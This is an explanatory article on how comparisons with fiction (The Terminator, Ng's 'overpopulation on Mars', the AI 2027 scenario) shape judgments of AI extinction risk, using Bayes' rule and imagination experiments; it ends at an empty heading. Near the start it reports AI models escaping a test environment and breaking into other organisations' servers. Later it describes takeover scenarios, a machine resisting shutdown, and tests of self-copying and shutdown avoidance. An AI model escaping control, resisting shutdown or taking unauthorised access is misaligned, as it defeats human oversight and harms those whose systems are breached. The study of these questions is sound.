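# How comparisons with fictional or impossible threats affect judgments of speculative technology risk

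## Background: three kinds of comparison and four kinds of shift

A speculative technology risk is a harm that a technology might cause but has not yet caused, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every day, but nobody can use past cases in this way for existential risk from AI, the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power, because it would happen once or not at all. People still judge such risks, usually by comparing them with something familiar, such as an older technology, a film, a silly worry, or a story about how events might go. Since the 1970s, psychologists, and later communication researchers and pollsters, have studied how much these comparisons change people's judgments.

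AI does have a growing record of accidents involving smaller harms. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the break-in as *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). PBS has reported other incidents, including three in which models from the AI company Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the frequency of extinctions can't be calculated from a count of break-ins, and people dispute how to infer the risk of one from the other.

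The international-relations scholar Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people use fictional examples about as readily as real ones because there have been few times when humanity came close to ending, and fewer still when the threat was new technology rather than plague. For AI, the best real comparison he had seen was gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter a virus in ways that can make it more dangerous. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had described the general habit in 1973. When an event seems so singular that the past looks irrelevant, they wrote, people make up stories that lead from the present to the event, and use how plausible those stories are, or how hard it is to come up with any, as a clue to its likelihood. They supposed that many readers had come out of a film about accidental nuclear war thinking such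 a war was more likely, but they based this on common experience and did not test it in an experiment.

Many of the comparisons have nothing to do with films. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain and nuclear fission among the things writers have compared AI to. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), members of the public gave their own metaphors for AI, including a fairy godmother, a floating brain and a wolf in sheep's clothing.

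All of these are analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogy as a comparison between two objects or systems that highlights respects in which people think them similar. An analogical argument uses the accepted similarities to support the conclusion that some further similarity exists. For example, noting that a new drug is chemically similar to an old one is an analogy, and concluding that it will therefore have the same side effects is an analogical argument. Such a conclusion may be well or badly supported, but it is never certain. Speakers in the AI debate often draw an analogy and leave the audience to infer the further similarity.

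### Three kinds of comparison

A science-fiction comparison likens a real technology, or a warning about it, to a fictional one. For AI the usual choice is *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film, in which a military computer network named Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to get rid of humanity. Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported in *James Cameron tried to warn us* that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for the Hugging Face break-in, but added that nothing like the films' Skynet was at hand. They also recall that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the possibility that machines might become able to decide to kill and act on the decision before people had agreed on any rules for them.

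The columnist Rich Lowry uses the same film for the opposite purpose in The Daily News' *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026). He finds AI doom implausible partly because people have seen how the film ends and so are unlikely to be foolish enough to give an AI nuclear weapons. Others use the film simply as a put-down. The cryptographer Matthew Green, to whom Drezner was replying, had divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and people who "saw Terminator too many times". A commentator in Fortune (2026) included both a dismissal and a warning within a few lines, complaining that the standard response to more than a decade of warnings had been "science fiction" and then warning of a "Terminator-style scenario".

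People who warn about AI do not necessarily choose this picture. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, told Scientific American in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She dislikes the association because it leads people to imagine a malevolent machine, and she sees no malevolence in actual AI systems.

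The same film can be used to alarm or to reassure, depending on how it is framed. A frame presents an issue in a way that makes some aspects prominent and so suggests how to judge it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that a frame can promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. His best-known illustration, borrowed from Kahneman and Tversky, involves a disease that threatens 600 people. Saying that a programme will save 200 of them and saying that 400 will die are two frames for the same programme. In Selva's use of the Terminator, the problem is a missing body of law, and the remedy is to write it before the machines arrive. In Lowry's, the danger is one stupid decision that a forewarned public will not take. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to influence its audience, because people bring their own ideas to what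 they read. Counting Terminators in newspapers would therefore measure how often journalists make the comparison, but learning its effect requires asking readers.

A dismissive analogy, which communication researchers call a "rebuttal analogy", likens a worry to an absurd or impossible one in order to reject it. The most famous example in the AI debate comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. It has several wordings. An early one appears in an interview with the news outlet Fusion, which the website Jezebel now carries as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The interview dates from February 2015 or slightly earlier, since a Robohub post linking to it, also titled *The case against killer robots* (2015), is dated 27 February. Asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, Ng said that he did not work on "preventing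 AI from turning evil" for the same reason "that I don't ...". He added that in hundreds of years people might be dying of pollution on a colonised Mars, and one might ask how anyone could not care, but it was still "just not productive to work on that right now".

By March 2016 Ng had shortened the remark. At a conference in San Francisco he said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, a written answer for Quora, he replaced the killer robots with "AI evil superintelligence" and pointed out that nobody had yet landed on Mars. The long version is an argument about what researchers should spend time on, and it depends on the assumption that work done now would not help later. The short versions are about worry and mostly leave out that argument.

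A vivid scenario is a concrete, detailed story of how a disaster would unfold. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the company's research until, in the ending titled "Race", they escape human control and wipe out humanity. Unlike *The Terminator*, *AI 2027* is meant as a forecast, though an uncertain one. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, volunteered to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style, and Kokotajlo and colleagues credit him with the fun parts.

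In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained how probable the team thought its story was. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, still considered 2027 the most likely year for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or early in the 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he would expect events to go more slowly about four times in five. Readers who have just followed the plot month by month may or may not keep that in mind.

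### What can change in the listener

These comparisons can change a person in at least four ways, and writers on the subject often measure one change and then discuss another.

The first is stated probability, or credence, which is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 100 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman observe in *Judgment under uncertainty* that people usually express beliefs about uncertain events in phrases like "chances are", and only occasionally as odds or probabilities, so a researcher who wants a credence generally has to ask for one. People can give credences even for events with no frequencies behind them. As Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note, theorists have extended probability to essentially unique events, and its laws still constrain the answers there. Anyone whose credence that AI will kill everybody is higher than their credence that it will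 kill at least a billion people has made a mistake, whatever the true figures are.

Worry is a feeling, and researchers typically ask people to rate it on a scale such as 1 to 7. It can differ from credence, since two people may both think a disaster 5 per cent likely when only one of them worries about it. Policy support is whether a person would back a particular measure, such as a licence for large AI models or a pause in their development. It depends on the risk, but also on what the measure costs and whether the person trusts whoever would enforce it. Attention is how much time and thought the issue gets, and where it ranks among other concerns. Ng's 2015 remark was, on its face, about attention, and his 2016 remark was about worry. He gave no probability in either, although a listener could easily infer one.

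Suppose a pollster asks Marta, a dentist, for her views on AI. She puts the chance that it causes human extinction this century at 5 per cent, rates her worry at 2 out of 7, opposes a licensing law because she thinks the government would bungle it, and has read nothing on the subject for months. That weekend she watches *The Terminator* with her son. When the pollster calls again on Monday, her worry is 5 and she has read three articles about military robots. Her credence is still 5 per cent, because she knows the film was fiction, and she still opposes the law because she thinks the government would bungle it. A researcher who measured only her worry would find that the film had a large effect, but one who measured only her credence or policy support would find none.

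The reverse can also happen. Suppose a friend with a good technical argument later persuades Marta that 1 per cent is a better estimate, and in the same conversation mentions that licensing would cost almost nothing. Her credence falls and her support for the law rises. Suppose instead that the friend only makes the joke about Mars. Marta laughs, keeps her estimate of 5 per cent, and stops reading the articles.

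### The size of a change

Suppose a researcher shows a frightening film clip to 100 people and a gardening clip to 100 others, then asks everyone how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The average answer is 10 per cent in the gardening group and 14 per cent in the frightening-clip group. That is a difference of 4 percentage points, or a 40 per cent increase, since 4 is 40 per cent of 10. Headlines may be more likely to use the 40 per cent figure.

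Whether 4 points is a lot depends partly on how much people's answers vary anyway. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the answers, usually measured by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation here is 20 points, *d* is 4/20, or 0.2. If it is 8 points, the same 4-point difference gives a *d* of 0.5. By a rough convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

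*d* makes it possible to compare effects measured on different scales. If the same clip raised average worry from 3.0 to 3.6 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, *d* for worry would be 0.4, twice the figure for credence. But no formula converts a *d* of 0.4 on worry into percentage points of belief.

The average difference of 4 points could mean that everybody moved a little, or that 92 people did not move at all and 8 jumped by 50 points each. With 100 people in each group, chance alone could also produce a difference of that size, because the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would be less than 2 points.

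### Three ways to study it

The film-clip study is a randomised experiment. The researcher assigns people to messages by chance, so the groups differ on average only in what they saw, and any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the message. This is the strongest design for showing cause, but it shows only the effect of one message against one alternative, in the people who took part, usually a few minutes later. The measured effect may differ depending on whether the alternative is a clip about gardening, a sober lecture on AI or no message at all.

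In a pre/post design, the researcher asks the same people the same question before and after the message. This shows who changed their answer and in which direction, which a comparison of two group averages hides. Without a control group, though, the design cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of answering twice. Suppose credence rises from 10 per cent before a clip to 14 per cent after it. If it would have risen to 13 per cent without the clip, because the first question made people think about the topic, the clip accounts for only 1 of the 4 points. Adding a control group that also answers twice solves this problem.

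In a correlational survey, researchers don't show people a message. They ask, for example, how many films about hostile robots people have seen and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then check whether the answers are correlated. Surveys can reach large and representative samples, and they can capture decades of film-going, which researchers cannot reproduce in a laboratory. However, they cannot establish why the answers are correlated. The films may have frightened people, frightened people may seek out such films, or younger people may both watch more of them and expect more from AI. Researchers can adjust for age and other factors they measured, but not for those they left off the questionnaire.

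## How a comparison could change a probability, and when it should

Marta, the dentist who thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction, kept that estimate after watching *The Terminator*. Whether she was right depends on whether the film is evidence about AI. One way to work that out is to use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The rule is simplest in odds. A credence of 5 per cent means 5 chances for and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. Then:

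new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If James Cameron would have made his film in 1984 whether or not AI was ever going to be dangerous, the ratio is 1, and Marta should keep her odds at 1 to 19, or 5 per cent. If film-makers instead have some ability to recognise real dangers, so that a film like this is 1.2 times as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it is not, her odds become 1.2 to 19, or about 5.9 per cent (1.2/20.2). To reach 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), she would need evidence with a ratio of about 2.1.

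Applying Bayes' rule in reverse shows how much weight someone gave a message. A person whose estimate rises from 10 to 14 per cent after watching a film clip has treated the clip as evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 1.5.

In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), the astronomer Martin Rees offers a small reason to go above 1. He remarks, half joking, that scientists are rotten forecasters, often worse than science-fiction writers. If writers have some skill at forecasting, their choice of subject is weak evidence. But Marta has known about the Terminator for decades, so her 5 per cent already reflects any evidence the film provides, and a friend who reminds her of it adds only a hint of what the friend thinks. She also can't count every later film about rebellious machines as new evidence, since many copy earlier ones.

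A story can also contain an argument. Marta might get the idea from a film that the operators of a military network could be unable to switch it off. If she then thinks about real networks and decides that this could happen, she has a good reason to raise her estimate, and the reason would be just as good if the idea had come from a manual.

### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, gave the mistake of treating films as evidence its usual name. *Generalization from fictional evidence*, an entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction. Yudkowsky wrote his main treatment, the 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, after years of bringing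 up advanced AI and hearing, more than half the time, "Oh, you mean like the Terminator movies", or *The Matrix*, or Asimov's robots.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who bring up the Terminator films treat them as a historical case, as if the events had happened on another planet much like Earth, and then wonder whether the same will happen here. He does not think they believe the films, since nobody who had seen them hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet was due to attack. He once made the same mistake himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers would not raise intelligence much, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character did not exist. He allows that Vinge's decision to write the character that way deserves some weight as a clue to what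 Vinge expected, equivalent to a likelihood ratio slightly above 1.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for keeping the ratio that low. The first is that writers choose events that are fun to watch. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and without a fight, although this may be much more probable than a heroic victory over robots. The second is that writers have to choose specific details, and every added detail makes the story as a whole less probable. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hero who enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a mysterious black discus with 45 per cent. That would express the writer's uncertainty honestly, but a real novelist has to pick one weapon.

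He measures the evidence that all this detail requires in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. He calls the claim that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, though the figure is only illustrative. On that figure, 98 bits of evidence would give the claim odds of 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, and another seven bits would raise it to about 97 per cent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to pick this future out from the others. A person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step, even if they answer no.

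The fallacy therefore affects what people pay attention to as well as what they believe. Yudkowsky complains that starting from such films makes people picture robot armies fighting humans in a long war and ask who will win, instead of considering how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much might depend on how it starts out. He supports this with conversations and analogies, but did not measure what viewers concluded.

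The converse error is to count a film against the risk. If Cameron would have made *The Terminator* whether or not AI was dangerous, its existence is not evidence that AI is safer. For the film to justify cutting Marta's estimate from 5 per cent to 1, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 0.19, meaning that film-makers were about five times as likely to make such a film if the danger were imaginary. But they also make films about real dangers, including two about asteroid impacts released in 1998. Marta should give the whole plot, with its time-travelling cyborgs, a probability close to zero, but her 5 per cent never depended on the plot. Rich Lowry does not make this error when he argues that the film has forewarned people. If it has changed what they will do, that is a good reason for a lower estimate.

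### The record of failed warnings

A better defence of dismissal relies on the track record of such warnings. People have been predicting the end of the world, or its total transformation, for thousands of years, and the world is still here. According to this argument, a new warning that sounds like a prophecy or a pulp novel is probably false too. Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, argues similarly in a chapter that grew out of a 2015 essay. Stephen Hawking had warned that self-improving machines could supersede humans, and Bishop responds that such predictions are not new in science or in science fiction. His example is the roboticist Kevin Warwick, who wrote in 1997 that robots with the brain power of an insect already existed and that robots with the brain power of a cat would come soon.

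Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and starting from one is often good practice. Students, for example, can predict when they will finish an essay more accurately from when they finished the last few than from their plan for this one. In Bayes' rule, the reference class supplies the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone considers the particular case.

For extinction, though, the record of past warnings is less informative than it looks. Anyone alive to check it will find that every warning of human extinction was wrong, even if several of the dangers were grave. Smaller disasters and near misses don't have this problem, because people survive to record them.

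There is also the question of which cases go in the class. Scott Alexander took this up on Astral Codex Ten in 2024, after reading a long online argument that people had once worried about coffee, that coffee had turned out to be safe, and that worries about AI would therefore come to nothing. He replied with warnings that people should have heeded and didn't, about tobacco, leaded petrol and the growing tension in Europe before the First World War. A critic who wants to use failed alarms as a rule of thumb, he argues, would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored true ones, and hardly anybody has tried. (He adds that the coffee example fails even on its own terms. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French one.)

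Alexander also explains why a single example carries so little weight. Somebody looking for a false alarm can always find one, whether or not AI is dangerous, so in terms of Bayes' rule the example has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. He admits that his own side does the same thing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander found this a helpful warning against overconfidence until he noticed that it had the same form as the coffee argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly notes that people found viruses hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. This shows that a danger can be real even if it is hard to conceive of, but not that AI is such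 a danger. The paper has stronger evidence in a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which many leading experts have signed, including some independent of the industry.

The choice of reference class can greatly change an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Both observations are true,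 but the sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group with 20 per cent. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from the lower figure to the higher one.

A history of false alarms is a fair reason to begin with a low estimate. But a critic who then ignores the arguments about AI itself is relying on one choice of reference class, and the other side can choose a different one.

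### Ng's argument without Mars

Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is easier to assess, because it contains an argument whose premises anyone can check. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng accepted the danger might arise some day. His argument was about timing, and he stated three premises for it over several years.

One claim is that the danger is remote. In the original interview, available on Splinter, he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and in 2019 he gave the same range for general intelligence in *Stanford's Robot Makers* (Stanford News). Another claim is that nobody can usefully work on the problem yet. The last is that there will be time later. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version of the remark that ends "we'll have plenty of time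 to figure it out".

All three are obviously true of overpopulation on Mars, where nobody lives. Whether they are true of AI depends on facts about AI, and Ng offered one in 2015. Translation programs had by then been trained on almost every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need quite different methods. This is a serious argument that doesn't depend on the comparison with Mars, though it has become weaker as translation has improved.

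Forecasts can also help test whether a threat is remote. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the worried. So even the sceptics, who put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand, did not share Ng's timescale for the technology. Their timescale for its consequences was more like his, with a median date of 2450 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 in the worried group.

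The premise that nobody can do useful work yet would be false if researchers could do work now that would also apply to later systems. The same project found a possible example in tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Both groups said they would change their estimates depending on what independent testers, such as the organisation METR, found, whereas nobody can run a comparable test on a Martian colony.

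Whether there will be time later depends on how much warning people get and how long a solution takes. Overpopulation gives plenty of warning. A colony of 1,000 people growing at 2 per cent a year would take more than 230 years to reach 100,000, and its growth would be easy to measure. AI might give much less warning, particularly if AI systems speed up AI research. Time can also run out when the danger is probably remote. Suppose the danger will most likely arrive in 50 years but has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 15, and a solution takes 15 years to develop. Waiting then means accepting a 10 per cent chance of being too late.

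Other writers use an absurd comparison only to introduce the subject. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* begins by noting that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. The essay then examines the evidence behind the AI estimates, and its case depends on that examination.

### What makes an analogy sound

Ng's comparison fails to prove its premises, but some analogies are good arguments. A theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner helps identify them. *Structure-Mapping* (1983) distinguishes attributes, which belong to one thing, from relations, which hold between two or more. Being yellow is an attribute of the sun, and revolving around it is a relation between a planet and the sun. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they drop the attributes and carry over the relations. They infer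 that the electron goes around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

People also carry over only some relations in an analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but people use only the difference in mass, because it belongs to a connected system. The sun attracts the planet and is much heavier, so the planet revolves around the sun. Gentner calls the preference for such connected systems, especially causal ones, "systematicity". She calls a likeness in looks alone, such as a sunflower's resemblance to the sun, "mere appearance", and says its power to explain is sharply limited.

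The theory describes how people interpret analogies, and a well-built analogy can still be wrong. But the theory helps a listener identify the causal claims to check against the real case. In *The Terminator*, the red eyes and the guns are attributes. The causal story is that people give a machine control of weapons, become alarmed and try to switch it off, and the machine attacks them to prevent it. Someone who uses the film to argue about AI is committed to that story, so a listener can ask whether real systems would resist being switched off.

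The comparison with nuclear weapons needs the same treatment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* points out that both technologies could endanger whole societies, but that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy. A policy that works because few people have a legitimate use for a bomb would not work for AI.

Ng's analogy is a good one by Gentner's standard. Mars and AI look nothing alike, and the relation he wants to carry over is that work on a problem now would be wasted because the problem is far off. The joke doesn't prove his point because he leaves the listener to assume that the problem with AI is far off too.

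### Ways a comparison might work on a listener

People who aren't calculating likelihood ratios may respond to a comparison for other reasons. One is that a film supplies a ready-made story, which makes the threat easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman described the habit of judging events more likely when they are easier to imagine, and later psychologists tested it by asking people to imagine events and then estimate their chances.

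Surface similarity affects which comparisons come to mind. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), people read a large set of stories and later wrote down any that new stories reminded them of. They mostly recalled stories with similar characters and objects. But when they rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to another, they relied on shared causal structure. People could recognize a sound match when shown both stories, but often didn't think of it unprompted.

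Gentner and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Gick and Holyoak that show how large the gap can be. The problem was to destroy a tumour with radiation without killing the healthy tissue around it, and the answer is to aim several weak beams at it from different sides. About 10 per cent of people normally think of this, compared with about 30 per cent after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort, and about 75 per cent after also getting a hint that the story might help. By the same reasoning, a news report about a walking robot will remind people of the Terminator much more readily than one about software that evades its operators, even if the software behaves more like Skynet.

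Absorption in a story might make people worry more about a threat without changing how likely they think it is. A viewer following a chase is not questioning the premise, and the fear may outlast the film. Ridicule could have the opposite effect by making a worry embarrassing to admit or not worth reading about. Experimenters have tested this by comparing joking dismissals with plain ones.

A listener may also start to question where the speaker got the idea. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists, among other arguments, the claim that a century of stories about robot takeovers has conditioned the public, so that its fear is not a rational assessment. Matthew Green's joke about the Terminator implies much the same about AI safety researchers. This doubt can be reasonable, up to a point. Suppose that Marta hears a warning from an engineer and gives it a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her probability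 from 5 per cent to 3/22, or about 14 per cent. If she then learns that the engineer got the whole idea from a film and would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, the ratio drops to 1 and she should go back to 5 per cent. She has no reason to go lower. A listener who concludes that AI is safe because a warning about it came from a film has made the converse error again.

### Three rival predictions

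These routes point in different directions, and people who write about AI risk disagree about which matters most.

The speakers in the argument recorded in *Why They Disagree* think fiction inflates fear. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people overestimate the danger of an armed AI exterminating humanity and that fiction fundamentally shapes what they expect of AI. If this is right, people who see more films about dangerous AI, or who have just been reminded of one, should give such dangers higher probabilities and report more worry than otherwise similar people.

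Many people who warn about AI predict the reverse, that fiction discredits real warnings. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture robots with guns and a time traveller will naturally find the idea ridiculous. If she is right, mentioning the Terminator alongside a serious warning should make the warning less persuasive.

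The third possibility is that fiction makes little difference to what people believe. Few people argue for this outright, though Entman's caution that a frame may fail to influence its audience leans that way, and the Forecasting Research Institute's project gives it some indirect support. Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. If that much discussion moves people so little, a passing mention of a film might do even less. But the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, most of whom had already thought about forecasting or AI. Someone who has never considered the question may be much easier to move.

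### The quarrel over the Terminator

People whose job is to explain AI risk have had little data for choosing between these predictions, and most have rejected the comparison. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious robots "a cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky said that everybody on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. The Future of Life Institute is trying to replace the story of malicious robots. According to Scientific American, it has sponsored a competition for imagined futures in which AI goes well and helped to run a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI.

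In 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that it was a mistake to distance AI risk from the Terminator films. In this argument, the case for worrying about AI is that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The films make sense to audiences for the same reasons. The argument also holds that the usual complaint, that real AI would not hate anybody, misreads the films, because Skynet attacks to preserve itself when its operators panic and try to shut it down. AI-risk researchers have long worried about this motive, since an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to remove whatever could stop it.

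skluug also suspects that people reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound silly, and thinks that this backfires. Much of what sounds silly in *The Terminator* is that a machine exterminates humanity. A speaker who says that the real danger is nothing like the film, and then describes a machine exterminating humanity, will leave the audience confused or suspicious.

The post concedes that the time travel is absurd, that the humans get a roughly fair fight, and that the film shows only one of the ways researchers think AI could go wrong. The fair fight seems the most damaging of these. The film spends a few lines on how Skynet came about and most of its running time on people beating robots in combat, so viewers may conclude that the remedy is to fight well or to avoid building robot soldiers. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in 2007, contrasting marching armies with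 a superintelligence that would win almost at once.

Piper worries that the film makes people think the danger is unreal, while skluug hopes it makes them pay attention. These are partly different outcomes, and the same sentence on a podcast could produce both. skluug's example of fiction helping a real cause is asteroid defence. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how people watched a comet hit Jupiter, the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew attention, and political support for tracking asteroids came at around the same time. Because the comet and the films came so close together, nobody can say how much of that support the films produced, and Ord was not optimistic that other causes could repeat it.

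## Experiments on imagined events and detailed scenarios

Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1973 that a film could make nuclear war seem more likely, but they had no experiment to support this. By 1978 psychologists had begun running experiments on imagined events. The early ones did not involve technology, and the subjects were mostly American students. But the researchers usually asked how likely the event was, which many later studies of films and AI did not.

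### Picturing an event

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, describes two experiments. In one, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Because both groups imagined a winner, the comparison can't show which group's expectations had changed.

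In the other experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match. The two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted, even though invitations depend heavily on it. Carroll also had some students explain why the imagined result had come about, but this did not affect their predictions more than imagining alone did.

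In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that people who imagined an event happening to them, such as winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could. The researchers also visited homeowners who did not yet have cable television, telling some about its benefits and asking others to imagine enjoying them. When the cable company later offered a subscription, about 47 per cent of those who had imagined having it signed up, compared with about 20 per cent of the others. The sign-ups measure behaviour rather than belief, and imagining cable may simply have made people want it more.

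Three years later, Cialdini, Steven Sherman and others studied events that are hard to imagine. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of the 1985 paper), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues point out that earlier studies had not shown what happens when people struggle to picture something. They invented an illness and told students it was spreading on campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while others were given vague or hidden ones, such as a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others imagined having the illness. Compared with those who only read about it, students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and students who imagined the difficult ones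 thought they were less likely to.

If the same happens with technology, asking someone to picture an AI catastrophe could lower their estimate of its likelihood. Someone who tries and fails to imagine how software could defeat humanity may take that failure as evidence that it won't happen. This is weak evidence, because people also find it hard to picture an inflamed liver, which is a real condition.

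### Repetition, memory and safety rules

People who watch many films about hostile machines imagine similar events repeatedly. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) studied repeated imagining in 30 Boston University students. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random into prompts for 90 future events, split equally among pleasant, unpleasant and neutral ones. The students spent 12.5 seconds imagining each event. The next day they imagined half of the events four times and the other half once, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

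Plausibility ratings for unpleasant events averaged 2.27 after one imagining that day and 2.77 after four. Ratings for pleasant events rose from 2.47 to 2.81. Ratings for neutral events rose from 2.66 to 2.79, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rise for unpleasant events was about 0.7 of the standard deviation of the ratings, which is fairly large. But unpleasant events started out less plausible than the others, and after four rounds all three kinds were about level, so repetition did not make unpleasant events seem more plausible than neutral ones. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility instead of likelihood because they feared that likelihood ratings would all be close to zero, which makes it hard to infer how repetition would affect judgments of probability.

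Repeatedly imagining an event can also make it seem less plausible. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) describe experiments in which this happened when people imagined how a past event might have turned out differently. Repeatedly imagining a worse outcome to an old near miss, such as a false nuclear alarm, may therefore not have the same effect as repeatedly imagining a future disaster.

*How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (Thomas, Hannula and Loftus, 2007) describes a 1985 experiment in which some people imagined being in a car accident and others imagined something irrelevant. When a supposed consumer group telephoned later, those who had imagined the accident agreed with more traffic-safety proposals. Imagining an event can therefore affect policy support as well, although this study does not show whether participants thought an accident had become more likely.

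Thomas and colleagues' own experiment revealed a problem with asking people whether they have changed their minds. In two sessions a week apart, 27 of 48 students imagined replacing their caffeinated soft drinks with something else. The average number of these drinks they reported having each week fell from 9.0 to 4.9, while a group that imagined replacing cigarettes went from 8.5 drinks to 8.0. When the researchers asked the first group what they had originally reported, the average answer was 6.2. Someone who says a film didn't change their view of AI may likewise be misremembering their old view, so researchers need to record that view beforehand.

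### Why imagining might work

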